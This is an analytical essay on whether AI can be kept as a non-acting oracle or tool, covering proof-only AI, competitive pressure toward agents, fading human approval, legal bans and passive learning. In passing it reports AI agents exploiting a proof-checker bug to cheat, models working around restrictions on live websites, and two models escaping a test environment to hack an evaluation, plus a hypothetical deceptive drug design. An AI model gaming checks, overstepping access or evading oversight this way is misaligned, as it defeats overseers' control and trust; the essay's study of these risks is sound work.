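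A pathogen recipe and a method for breaking a cipher differ in how much work remains after somebody reads the answer. The recipe still requires a laboratory, materials and practice. A complete method for breaking a cipher is already close to a working attack, since a programmer can turn it into software that anyone with a suitable computer can run. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly right that answering is acting when the answer is this close to usable. It doesn't matter whether the AI has goals, because the reader can supply them.

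### What proof could matter that much?

The cryptographic findings are also relevant to a proposal meant to avoid Alice's problem. Developers could build an AI that only outputs proofs of mathematical statements people have chosen. A simple, trusted program would check each proof, so few people would need to read what the AI wrote.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond by asking which statement, once proved, would help people stop the next AI from acquiring a laboratory and ruining the future. Some defenders answer that the world should ban every AI except those that write proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares think this might work, but the ban would protect people without any help from the proofs. Other defenders are confident that somebody will eventually think of an important statement to prove. But "I am safe to use" is not a mathematical statement, and people who knew how to turn it into one would understand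 intelligence so well that they could probably design a safe AI directly.

Some critics accuse defenders of such plans of imagining a narrow AI when they explain why it is safe, and an almost unlimited one when they explain why it is useful. As evidence that usefulness and generality go together, these critics point out that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, did not transform the economy, and that people began to expect a transformation when they saw ChatGPT, which is far more general.

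An AI restricted to mathematics could still do harm, even though its subject is abstract. Banks, hospitals and armies use ciphers that are secure only if certain calculations are too hard for an attacker. A short proof that one of these calculations is easy could affect everyone who uses a cipher that depends on it, and a computer could check the proof.

This does not fully meet the challenge, which asks for a proof that would protect people from a dangerous AI. Breaking a cipher mostly helps attackers, at least until its users replace it. Proving that a new cipher is secure would help defenders more, but it would protect their data without preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI.

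The findings also came from general models rather than proof-only systems. General models can read the literature, look for a promising weakness, write programs to test it and explain the result. The operators of a proof-only AI would first have had to give it a precise statement to prove, such as that a certain procedure recovers a secret key within a certain number of steps. Devising that procedure is a large part of the discovery. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the hard part is knowing what to prove.

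Yudkowsky and Soares also set a very high standard for usefulness. They want to know how a restricted AI could save the world from unrestricted ones, and they report that they have found no narrow plan that would. A chip designer who wants to know that a circuit always multiplies correctly has a more modest aim, which a machine-checked proof would achieve. An AI that only produces proofs could be valuable to that designer and still do nothing about the danger that worries them. Calling such a system "safe but useless" is therefore too strong, although it might be fair to say that it doesn't solve the problem Yudkowsky and Soares raise.

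The arrangement's safety also depends on the checker. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. When they got stuck, one found a bug in the automatic checker that let it replace the problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly to other agents. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but could not stop the cheating. The proofs that passed were correct proofs of the wrong statements. This is a reason to keep the checker small and to prevent the AI from changing the question.

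### Which answers people can check

Defenders of oracles can reply that nobody has to act on an answer. People can check it first, put it aside until they understand it, or reject it. Whether this removes the danger depends on how hard the answer is to check compared with how hard it was to find.

Some answers are far harder to find than to check. Finding two large prime numbers that multiply to a given 600-digit number may be beyond every computer in the world, but anyone with a laptop can check a proposed pair in a moment by multiplying them. Many problems in scheduling and engineering also have good solutions that are hard to find but easy to recognise.

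According to Genewein and colleagues, AI has found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that could let an ordinary user take control of a machine, and has drafted repairs for them. Programmers can confirm a flaw by exploiting it on an isolated computer, then test the repair by trying the same attack again. Checking that the repair has not introduced another flaw is much harder, especially if the repair's author wanted to hide one. Tests cover only what the testers thought to check, and a deliberate back door would be something they had not considered.

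Checking whether an answer is correct is also different from checking whether it is safe to share. The more thoroughly someone verifies an attack on a cipher, the more certain they can be that it is dangerous. People then have to delay sharing it or refuse to, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they restricted their findings. This worked because specialists understood the significance of the findings before anyone published them, but it may not work for long. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure, warned in December 2026 that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

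Advice about politics or strategy is among the hardest to check. A government that asks how to respond to an ultimatum can follow only one course, and will never see what the others would have led to. It has to judge the argument for the advice instead, and persuasion does the most damage there. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the share of an adviser's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the adviser had lied. The government may also be unable to delay its decision, because the ultimatum has a deadline.

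Medicine is the most instructive case because people check new drugs even though checking one can take longer than inventing it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it worked. Regulators require trials in which some patients receive the drug and others don't, so they don't need to understand it completely or trust its manufacturer, which has reasons to exaggerate. Alice could treat an AI's recipe the same way, starting with cells and animals and stopping at the first sign of trouble. She would still be carrying out the AI's instructions, but in small steps that she could reverse.

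This is a strong reply to the claim that all safety disappears as soon as an AI affects the world, but a trial detects only the harms that appear while somebody is looking for them. Human manufacturers can hide bad results, but they don't know how to design a drug that works safely for five years and then causes harm in the sixth. A superintelligence that wanted to deceive Alice might know how, and its drug would pass a five-year trial. If the AI had made a mistake instead, the harm would not be timed to appear after the trial, and Alice would be much more likely to find it.

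## The case that the restriction will not last

Some critics of disabling expect competitive pressure to lead an AI's owners to lift the restriction, even if a restricted AI would be safe and useful. For example, a company that tests an AI's recipe in small, reversible steps will usually reach the market later than a rival that doesn't.

### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made the best-known case for building tools instead of agents. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and wrote it as a review of the organisation that later became MIRI. He thought its staff had overlooked the kind of software people already used every day. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the driver the best one. The driver can ask for another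 route or ignore the advice, and the program has no goal that would give it a reason to trick anyone.

Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ by a single instruction. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool displays it with its likely results and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can always choose the display. He believed this separation was possible with practically all existing software and concluded that people should expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

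Yudkowsky replied the same year. West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, summarizes his reply as denying that tool AI is easy to build or obviously how people would develop advanced AI. In 2012, plenty of software already acted without human approval. Engine computers adjusted a car's fuel mixture automatically, and trading programs bought and sold shares faster than a person could read a suggestion.

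Others told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's theories about giving AI good goals, so the remedy had to be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the institute, but it means that a tool stays a tool only while somebody prevents people from changing it. Karnofsky himself described how a change might begin, with a tool asking permission to collect more data and its programmers dropping particular steps of human review once they had seen those steps work as intended.

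By 2016 he still thought tool AI had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool.

### The price of approving every step

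In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that competition will remove the human from the process even if tool AIs are feasible. The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the slowest remaining part, here the human, comes to dominate the total time.

Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes another ten to approve it. A firm that removes the person halves its time. If the next model needs only one minute, removing the person cuts the time from 11 minutes to one, which makes the firm 11 times as fast. With a model that needs six seconds, removing the person makes it about 100 times as fast. The benefit of removing the person therefore grows as the AI gets faster, even though the person works as quickly as before. Genewein and colleagues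 expect the same pressure across the economy, because tasks that still need people will become bottlenecks once AI makes other mental work cheap.

Gwern's extreme case is high-frequency trading. If a human supervisor accounted for half the delay in each trade, improving the algorithm could never make trades more than twice as fast. Firms therefore don't have people supervise each trade, and Gwern isn't surprised that a malfunction can cost a firm like Knight Capital a lot of money before anyone works out what went wrong.

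In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and people chose among the moves it suggested. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The remaining players mostly prepare openings in advance. Gwern also points to the US military, which insisted that people would always authorise a drone's attack, but by 2019 was discussing autonomous weapons whose attacks people could only audit afterwards.

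The argument is weaker in some cases than in others. A drug company that will spend years on trials loses almost nothing if a chemist spends a week reading the AI's recipe. Human review is also worth the delay if it catches expensive mistakes. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". The essay also claims that acting makes systems more intelligent, but this conclusion doesn't depend on that claim.

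### When the best plan is to let the tool act

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2012 oracle paper, argues in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a tool's own advice can give its owner a reason to lift the restriction. He imagines an owner asking the tool for the most effective plan the owner could carry out with the available resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so for almost any goal, he argues, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal.

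Suppose the user of the Lisbon travel assistant allows it only to answer questions, then asks for the cheapest way to fly. Fares change at all hours, so the cheapest plan may be to check them every minute for a month and buy as soon as they drop, which is impractical by hand. An honest assistant would then recommend connecting it to the airline and the stored card. It doesn't need a hidden desire for freedom to recommend this, because it is only ranking plans by price.

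Google Maps is harmless because it can choose only among routes, and none of them involves changing Google Maps. A planner that can suggest anything has no such limit, so it could be dangerous even though, as one reader objected, people who ask Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells don't get a route to Timbuktu. A tool's owner can also make it an agent by carrying out a plan it suggests. This can happen even if the tool is told to complete a finite task and stop, which another reader thought would keep it from turning itself into an agent.

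The owner has to agree to the change, and can easily refuse if it is recommended openly. Armstrong warns that the change could instead be a side effect of a complicated plan, or that people could come to consult the tool so often, and follow it so faithfully, that it might as well be acting. A third reader asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Over the next few years, people did make tools more like agents through such small steps.

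### From text to purchases in four years

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only answer users, and it drew only on its training data. OpenAI changed that by introducing plugins on 23 March 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023). In its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, the company noted that a language model by itself can only "emit text", and that somebody or something else has to follow any instructions in that text. Plugins, the first of which came from companies such as Expedia and Instacart, could follow those instructions. Users had been asking for them since ChatGPT's launch.

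OpenAI was cautious at first. Its browsing plugin could read web pages but not submit forms, and the model's programs ran on a machine with no internet access. The company's testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent emails. OpenAI gave access to a small group of users and planned to add more gradually.

Two weeks later, West asked readers to score the predictions of 2012. One reader replied that both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become far more general than the defenders of tools expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Another predicted that developers would build agents by default unless people coordinated to prevent it. He said he would consider himself very wrong if the leading systems were still basically autocomplete five years later.

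He didn't have to wait that long. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* announced a public test of a model that could operate a computer by moving the cursor, clicking and typing. In 2025 Google was developing an agent that could watch a user do a task once and then plan similar ones, and Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a simple explanation: users wanted agents and investors were excited about them.

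Personal agents followed in 2026. OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September for its more expensive plans, and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that they can browse, send email and make purchases through any account the user connects. Their main rival is Meta's Muse. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, though some of them may not use it regularly.

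Programmers adopted agents earlier. Anthropic reports that on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects with signs of a coding agent more than doubled between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. Users of Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, averaged 20 hours a week with it.

These dates fit Gwern's forecast much better than Karnofsky's. But OpenAI set its 2023 limits itself and was free to lift them, so the dates don't show that every restriction must fail. Nobody has yet tested a restriction that a company's competitors also had to obey.

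### How the human left the loop

Claude Code also provides the best data on how human approval changes as users gain experience. By default, it used to ask the user before each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

In August 2026 Anthropic dropped step-by-step approval as the default for most Claude Code subscribers. An automatic check now reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or hard to reverse. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users had been approving 97% of requests, many probably by reflex. A quarter of interactive sessions already began with the permission system switched off. Among business customers, users of the automatic mode finished about 25% more proposed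 code changes, though this may be because keen programmers adopted it sooner.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one request for permission with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real programmer would, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. But the decline over a session would be expected if people tire of reviewing requests.

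This is a stronger argument for removing the human than Gwern's point about speed. A slow reviewer may be worth the delay if they prevent disasters, but a reviewer who misses six dangerous commands out of seven is hard to justify. It is also a problem for anyone who relies on human approval to keep an AI a tool, because the approval may become a formality long before anyone abolishes it.

People still supervise agents to some extent. When Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to involve a human, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic still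 recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. These users no longer approve every action in advance, so they depend on noticing trouble in time to stop it.

### Abilities that developers have taken back

Developers sometimes take access away after granting it. Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

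This is disabling in the plain sense, and Anthropic did it quickly after an incident. It made testing less realistic, which is a drawback for a developer that wants to know how its models behave online. But its customers' agents kept their access. Thirteen days later, the company announced that the automatic mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. The two decisions are compatible, since a check on each action might make an agent safe enough to leave online, but the second gave subscribers' agents more autonomy.

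Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that by late November staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI were debating a larger withdrawal, which would keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some wanted to stop training new models. A milder option, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, was to offer the strongest systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

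Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. The article also mentions an incident that supports the first claim. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment without needing public users to get out, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

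Keeping a model inside the company that built it helps prevent misuse by criminals because it restricts who can use the model, but it doesn't restrict what the model can do. A model that writes code and runs experiments for its developer may have access to more valuable systems than a chatbot that answers the public. To guard against misalignment, the developer would also have to limit the model's access inside the company, and the people who could lift those limits are the ones with the most work for the model to do.

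In the second half of its reply, Anthropic says it "might" hold back a model at its own expense, and doing so would mean resisting the economic pressure Gwern describes. But Anthropic doesn't promise to do this, and a company that holds back alone loses customers to one that doesn't.

### Where the intelligence sits

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build useful agents and that humans need not always be involved in their decisions. But he argues that most of an agent's intelligence comes from a model that only predicts the next piece of text in a fixed body of data. At the time of GPT-3.5, he estimated, developers spent 99.9% of the computing power on this predictor, and a light "adapter" turned it into a chatbot. He compares the predictor to a forklift, which does the heavy lifting whatever people attach to it.

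If Barak is right, a society that gave up agents would keep most of AI's intelligence, and Gwern's claim that tools must fall far behind would be too strong. The 99.9% figure is out of date, because developers have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning. Barak's argument may still hold if training on fixed data still supplies most of what a model knows.

Barak's view supports the usefulness of tools, but it also implies that they will be harder to keep as tools. When nearly all the resources needed to build an agent go into the predictor, anyone who has the predictor can easily add the rest. Hobbyists did this within weeks of GPT-4's release, when they built Auto-GPT.

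### Holding the line by law

If competition removes the restriction, the obvious remedy is to apply it to every competitor. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes this in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He describes artificial general intelligence as combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and wants governments to prevent anyone from building a system that matches or exceeds top human ability in all three. Developers could still build "Tool AI" that lacks this combination, such as a highly intelligent but narrow system for designing drugs, or a general assistant under close human control.

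Under Aguirre's proposal, governments would first require companies to measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI. They would then cap it, partly through security features built into the chips. Aguirre thinks this is enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. Less dangerous systems would face lighter rules. Laws that require an off switch are more modest, since they leave agents legal.

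Aguirre also wants strict liability for developers of systems that combine all three properties, meaning that they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Liability would change the calculation in Gwern's argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that removing a reviewer saves a firm $50 per job, and that an unsupervised agent causes a $1 million accident once in 10,000 jobs, for an expected damage of $100 per job. The firm saves money by removing the reviewer if other people bear the damage, but if the firm has to pay, it saves an average of $50 per job by keeping a reviewer who prevents every such accident.

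However, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands would prevent only about $14 of that damage and cost $50, while an automatic check that catches 89% would prevent $89. Strict liability might therefore make agents safer without returning them to human control. Keeping them as tools would require a ban, or liability heavy enough to have the same effect.

### What an inspector would have to find

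A ban on agents needs some way to recognise one, which is hard to do from the model alone. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that Claude could operate a computer "when run through the appropriate software setup". The programmer Simon Willison, who tried the system on the day of its release, reports in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024) that the customer, not Anthropic, provided the computer for the model to control, and sent the model text and screenshots in the usual way.

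Suppose the model is given a picture of an airline's booking page and answers that the next step is to click "Pay". If the answer appears on a screen for a person to read, the model is an oracle. If a short program reads the answer, clicks the button and sends back a new picture, the same model is part of an agent. The numbers in the model are identical in both cases, and the chips do the same work. Only Karnofsky's final instruction differs, and it is now often in software that the model's developer never sees.

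An inspector would therefore have to find out what happens to the answers. In its 2026 study, Anthropic could not reliably link a customer's separate requests into a single session, or tell whether the financial trades its models ordered were real or simulated, even though it runs the models. Some of the agents that looked autonomous may have had a person checking their work later. Conversely, a customer who has to prove that a human approves each action could easily fake this with a program that always answers "yes". A law that demanded real approval would have to define it as more than a person's agreement, because the testers who let through most of the dangerous commands were real people.

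Providers can look for patterns, such as thousands of requests arriving too quickly for anybody to have read the answers. That would catch a trading program but probably miss an agent that sends a few emails an hour. If users can download the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, they can run it on private hardware, where no provider sees their requests.

Aguirre's caps avoid some of this difficulty by limiting computing power instead of conduct. Large training runs need many specialised chips, which are easier to count than small programs. But a cap on training restricts how capable a model can become, whether or not it acts, so it would also rule out the most powerful oracles. A government that wanted to allow those oracles and forbid agents would have to control who could run the models and keep the weights from being stolen or copied.

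## Does a learning system need to act in order to learn?

Competition is one reason for builders to let an AI act. Another, according to Gwern, is that acting makes a system more intelligent as well as more profitable. A system that can act can look for the data it needs, while a tool has only the data people give it. If he is right, a company that keeps its AI from acting will get worse advice from it and also operate more slowly.

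Whether learning requires action matters to both sides of the argument over disabling AI. If it does, a paralysed AI will stay too weak to plan anything dangerous, but builders who want a capable AI would have a strong reason not to paralyse it. If a system can learn what it needs from a fixed collection of data, builders could have a brilliant oracle without letting it act, but the sealed machine might also become far more capable than its owners realise.

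Passive learning means learning from data that the learner did not help choose or produce. A student learns passively by reading laboratory reports and actively by running the experiments. Acting could help a learner find out what causes what, get the most informative data, or see the consequences of its own mistakes.

### Cause and effect

Suppose 45% of the mice in a colony have both a certain gut bacterium and an inflamed gut, 45% have neither, 5% have only the bacterium and 5% have only the inflammation. Either the bacterium causes the inflammation, or an inflamed gut lets the bacterium thrive. Both explanations fit these percentages equally well, so counting a million more mice would not show which is correct.

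The researcher can find out with an intervention, which means setting a variable herself instead of observing its value. She gives the bacterium to mice chosen at random. If it causes inflammation, about 90% of them will have inflamed guts. If inflammation lets the bacterium thrive, adding the bacterium makes no difference, and about 50% will, as before. With X for the bacterium and Y for inflammation, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.9 either way, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.9 if X causes Y and 0.5 if Y causes X.

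If nine out of ten treated mice have inflamed guts, that result is about 40 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. The researcher has learned more about the cause from this experiment on ten mice than they could from a million observations.

An observer can sometimes work out the direction of causation without an experiment, for example by seeing which change comes first. Usually somebody has to intervene, but it need not be the learner. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a learner can in principle identify the direction by seeing how one variable responds when something shifts the other. If a vet gives the colony an anti-inflammatory drug and the bacterium then becomes rarer, anyone who reads the vet's records can infer that inflammation was helping the bacterium.

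### Choosing the next question

A chemist wants to know the concentration, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which a solution turns cloudy. She tests 0.5 first. If the solution is cloudy, she tests 0.25, and otherwise 0.75. Each test halves the range that could contain the threshold, so after ten tests the range is 1/1,024 wide.

Now suppose a learner only receives results of tests at random concentrations. It has to wait until one test happens to fall just below the threshold and another just above it. It takes about 2,000 random tests on average to narrow the range to 0.001, and about 4,700 to be 95% sure of doing so.

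Gwern cites the general result from a survey by the computer scientist Burr Settles. Choosing the tests reduces the number a learner needs from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the error it can tolerate. For one more decimal place of accuracy, the random learner needs ten times as much data, while the chemist needs only three or four more tests.

This is a toy problem with one unknown and perfectly reliable tests, and choosing the tests usually helps less in practice. The learner also doesn't always have to choose them. Someone who already knew the threshold could show a student one test just below it and one just above, and the student would know as much as the chemist. Good textbooks teach in much this way, but only about thresholds that someone has already found.

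Gwern uses "action" in a very broad sense, and many of the examples in the essay are decisions that affect nothing outside the computer. A neural network can decide which part of a picture to examine closely, how long to think about a hard problem, or which examples in its archive to study next. It can also search for a better design for another network. Such decisions help a system think and improve its performance, but a paralysed AI could make all of them, so the examples don't show that a system needs to affect anything outside its computer.

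Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can never be worse than a tool, because an agent can always choose to act as a tool by only answering questions. As Gwern acknowledges, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is, which a builder worried about safety would want to know.

### Small mistakes that grow

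Gwern's stronger argument is that expert data contains few examples of the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them. A car that learned to drive from recordings of a careful driver has no examples of what to do when it is halfway onto the pavement. If it drifts a little, it reaches a situation unlike any in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if an imitation learner chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations its expert meets, it can make on the order of T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps.

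In a bad case, the learner never recovers from its first mistake. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making that mistake at each step, it will spend an average of about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples that number. A learner that recovered immediately would average 0.1 steps off course in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

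The usual remedy is practice under supervision. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a method in which the learner drives and the expert marks the right action for every situation the learner gets into. The learner then trains on the old and new examples together and drives again. The new examples show it how to recover from its mistakes. The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to the length of the task, T, provided the expert could recover from a wrong action within a few steps. The method outperformed earlier ones at steering a car in the game *Super Tux Kart* and at playing *Super Mario Bros.* If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, practice may not improve the guarantee at all, because the expert's advice comes too late for the learner to recover.

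Later work made passive imitation look better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that a learner trained only on recordings can keep its error growing in proportion to T, if it uses a common training objective called log loss. To see why, suppose that a learner chooses from a limited number of driving rules and finds one that matches the expert at every step of 1,000 recorded journeys. That rule will probably depart from the expert's on only a small fraction of new journeys. Even if each departure ruins all the remaining steps, the expected error is at most that fraction multiplied by T.

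The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the expert's rule is among those the learner considers. Foster and colleagues also proved that practice with an expert cannot improve on this result without further assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion about the worst case. When Foster and colleagues trained networks by imitation to control a simulated walking robot and play an Atari game, the networks did no worse on longer tasks. The researchers still expect practice to help with many real tasks, and think existing theory is too coarse to explain when.

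Compounding error is mainly a problem for systems that act. A forecaster that answers each question with a single number has no later steps for a mistake to affect. But an oracle that writes a 50-page plan has the same problem as the car, because a language model chooses each word based on the words it has already written.

### Kittens in a carousel

The best-known experiment on passive learning dates from 1963, when the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lit carousel. One kitten walked freely, and a mechanism carried its partner through the same movements, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. The kittens spent three hours a day there for eight weeks, according to *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020).

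Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had only ridden showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to move itself to develop visual skills. In a later experiment, each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. It passed the test with the first eye and failed with the second, so the riders in the first experiment had not simply become reluctant to move.

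Other researchers had trouble replicating these results. One team suspected that the riders had been bored, so they gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others operate a go-cart by lifting their heads. These kittens could not walk, but they learned to judge depth. Bermejo and colleagues point out that the kittens were not completely passive, since they moved their heads and paid attention.

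The riders may have seen depth as well as the walkers did. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* mentions the possibility that they had normal visual experiences but had not yet learned to connect them to their own movements. If so, the experiment is about learning to coordinate movement, which an oracle doesn't need to do.

### Two networks, one set of experiences

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the kitten experiment with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. An active network played Atari games. A passive network of the same design trained on exactly the same examples in the same order but played only when the researchers tested it. They called this "tandem" learning, after the bicycle on which only the front rider steers.

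The passive network had an advantage over the kittens that rode, because its data included the active network's actions and the rewards that followed. It still generally failed to learn to play well across 57 games. After 100 million steps of training, the two networks ranked different actions highest in more than three-quarters of situations on average.

In a second version, the passive network began as an exact copy of a trained player. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on recordings of those games. Although the recordings showed the same style of play the copy had started with, its play quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games.

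Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to actions that rarely appear in the recordings. A good player seldom makes bad moves, so the passive network has little data for estimating their value. If it overestimates a bad move, it will choose that move when it plays. An active network that made the same mistake would try the move, score badly and correct its estimate. In line with this explanation, the passive network did better when the active one made more random moves. It also improved substantially when 10% to 20% of its data came from its own play, and the gap disappeared when half did.

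These experiments don't rule out successful passive learning. At any time, the passive network was learning from recordings of only the latest million steps, while other researchers have had good results with recordings of all 200 million. Ostrovski and colleagues think the size of the dataset explains the difference. They also tested mainly one family of learning methods, in which the network estimates how much reward each action will bring.

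For an oracle, the pattern of errors is more worrying than the low scores. The two networks gave similar values to the moves the active player usually made, but their values differed more for other moves. People often consult an adviser because they are considering an action nobody has tried, and passive data contain the least evidence about such actions.

### What language models learned from text

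Language models seem to be the strongest evidence for passive learning. They learned to translate, write programs and explain scientific ideas by predicting a fixed body of text they had no part in producing.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system that only fits observed data can learn associations but cannot reason about actions or experiments. The mouse colony illustrates his point. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that passive data can include the results of experiments. The internet has many reports of people changing something and seeing what happened, both in scientific articles and in accounts of how somebody fixed a program. A reader can learn as much from the results of an experiment as the person who did it.

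Researchers tested whether a network could even learn to experiment from recordings of experiments. They invented systems of five variables, A to E, connected differently each time. In the recordings, an expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action. The network learned only by imitating these recordings.

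In every training system, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The network then acted in new systems where D was an important influence on E. It ran its experiments, found the connection and achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy much better than they matched simple rules based on correlation. In a harder version with ten variables, the network received a cue showing which five mattered, and it learned to experiment on only those five, even when that combination had never appeared in the recordings.

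The team also gave Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, four worked examples of a puzzle in which it had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. One of these features was never the answer in the examples. Chinchilla could still solve new puzzles where that feature was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

The systems in these experiments were small and had no feedback loops, and the networks imitated experts who already knew how to experiment. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. The five-variable network had to act when it met a new system, because it could not work out the connections by watching alone. So passive training can teach a system how to do an experiment, but not the result of one that nobody has done.

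### What the theorems about agents prove

Richens and Everitt proved a result that might seem to settle the question. It concerns an agent that has to make good decisions after its environment changes. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She cannot experiment on them by making random decisions, but she knows which treatment they have had. To assess their risks correctly, she needs to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

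The theorem covers an agent that, after any change in a large class, knows what has changed and makes the best decision. The class includes any change that sets or transforms a variable without regard to the others, and any random mixture of such changes. In almost every decision problem of the kind the theorem covers, somebody who could see all of the agent's decisions could reconstruct a complete causal model of everything that affects the agent's success. The proof works by gradually varying the mixture of changes and finding the points where the agent switches from one decision to another. The probabilities in the model can be calculated from these points.

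If the agent's decisions are nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that anyone with a good causal model can work out good decisions after such changes.

The theorem therefore concerns what a robust agent must have learned, and it holds however the agent learned it, even if the agent has never acted. The doctor could have gained most of her causal knowledge from trials that other people ran. The proof assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment it is judging, as with a diagnosis, so the theorem applies more directly to an oracle than to a robot.

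The theorem does limit what an oracle can learn from poor data. A system that knows only the four percentages for the mouse colony cannot reliably predict what will happen when somebody introduces the bacterium, because it cannot tell from those percentages what causes what. More computing power would not help. The training data must include an intervention or some other clue.

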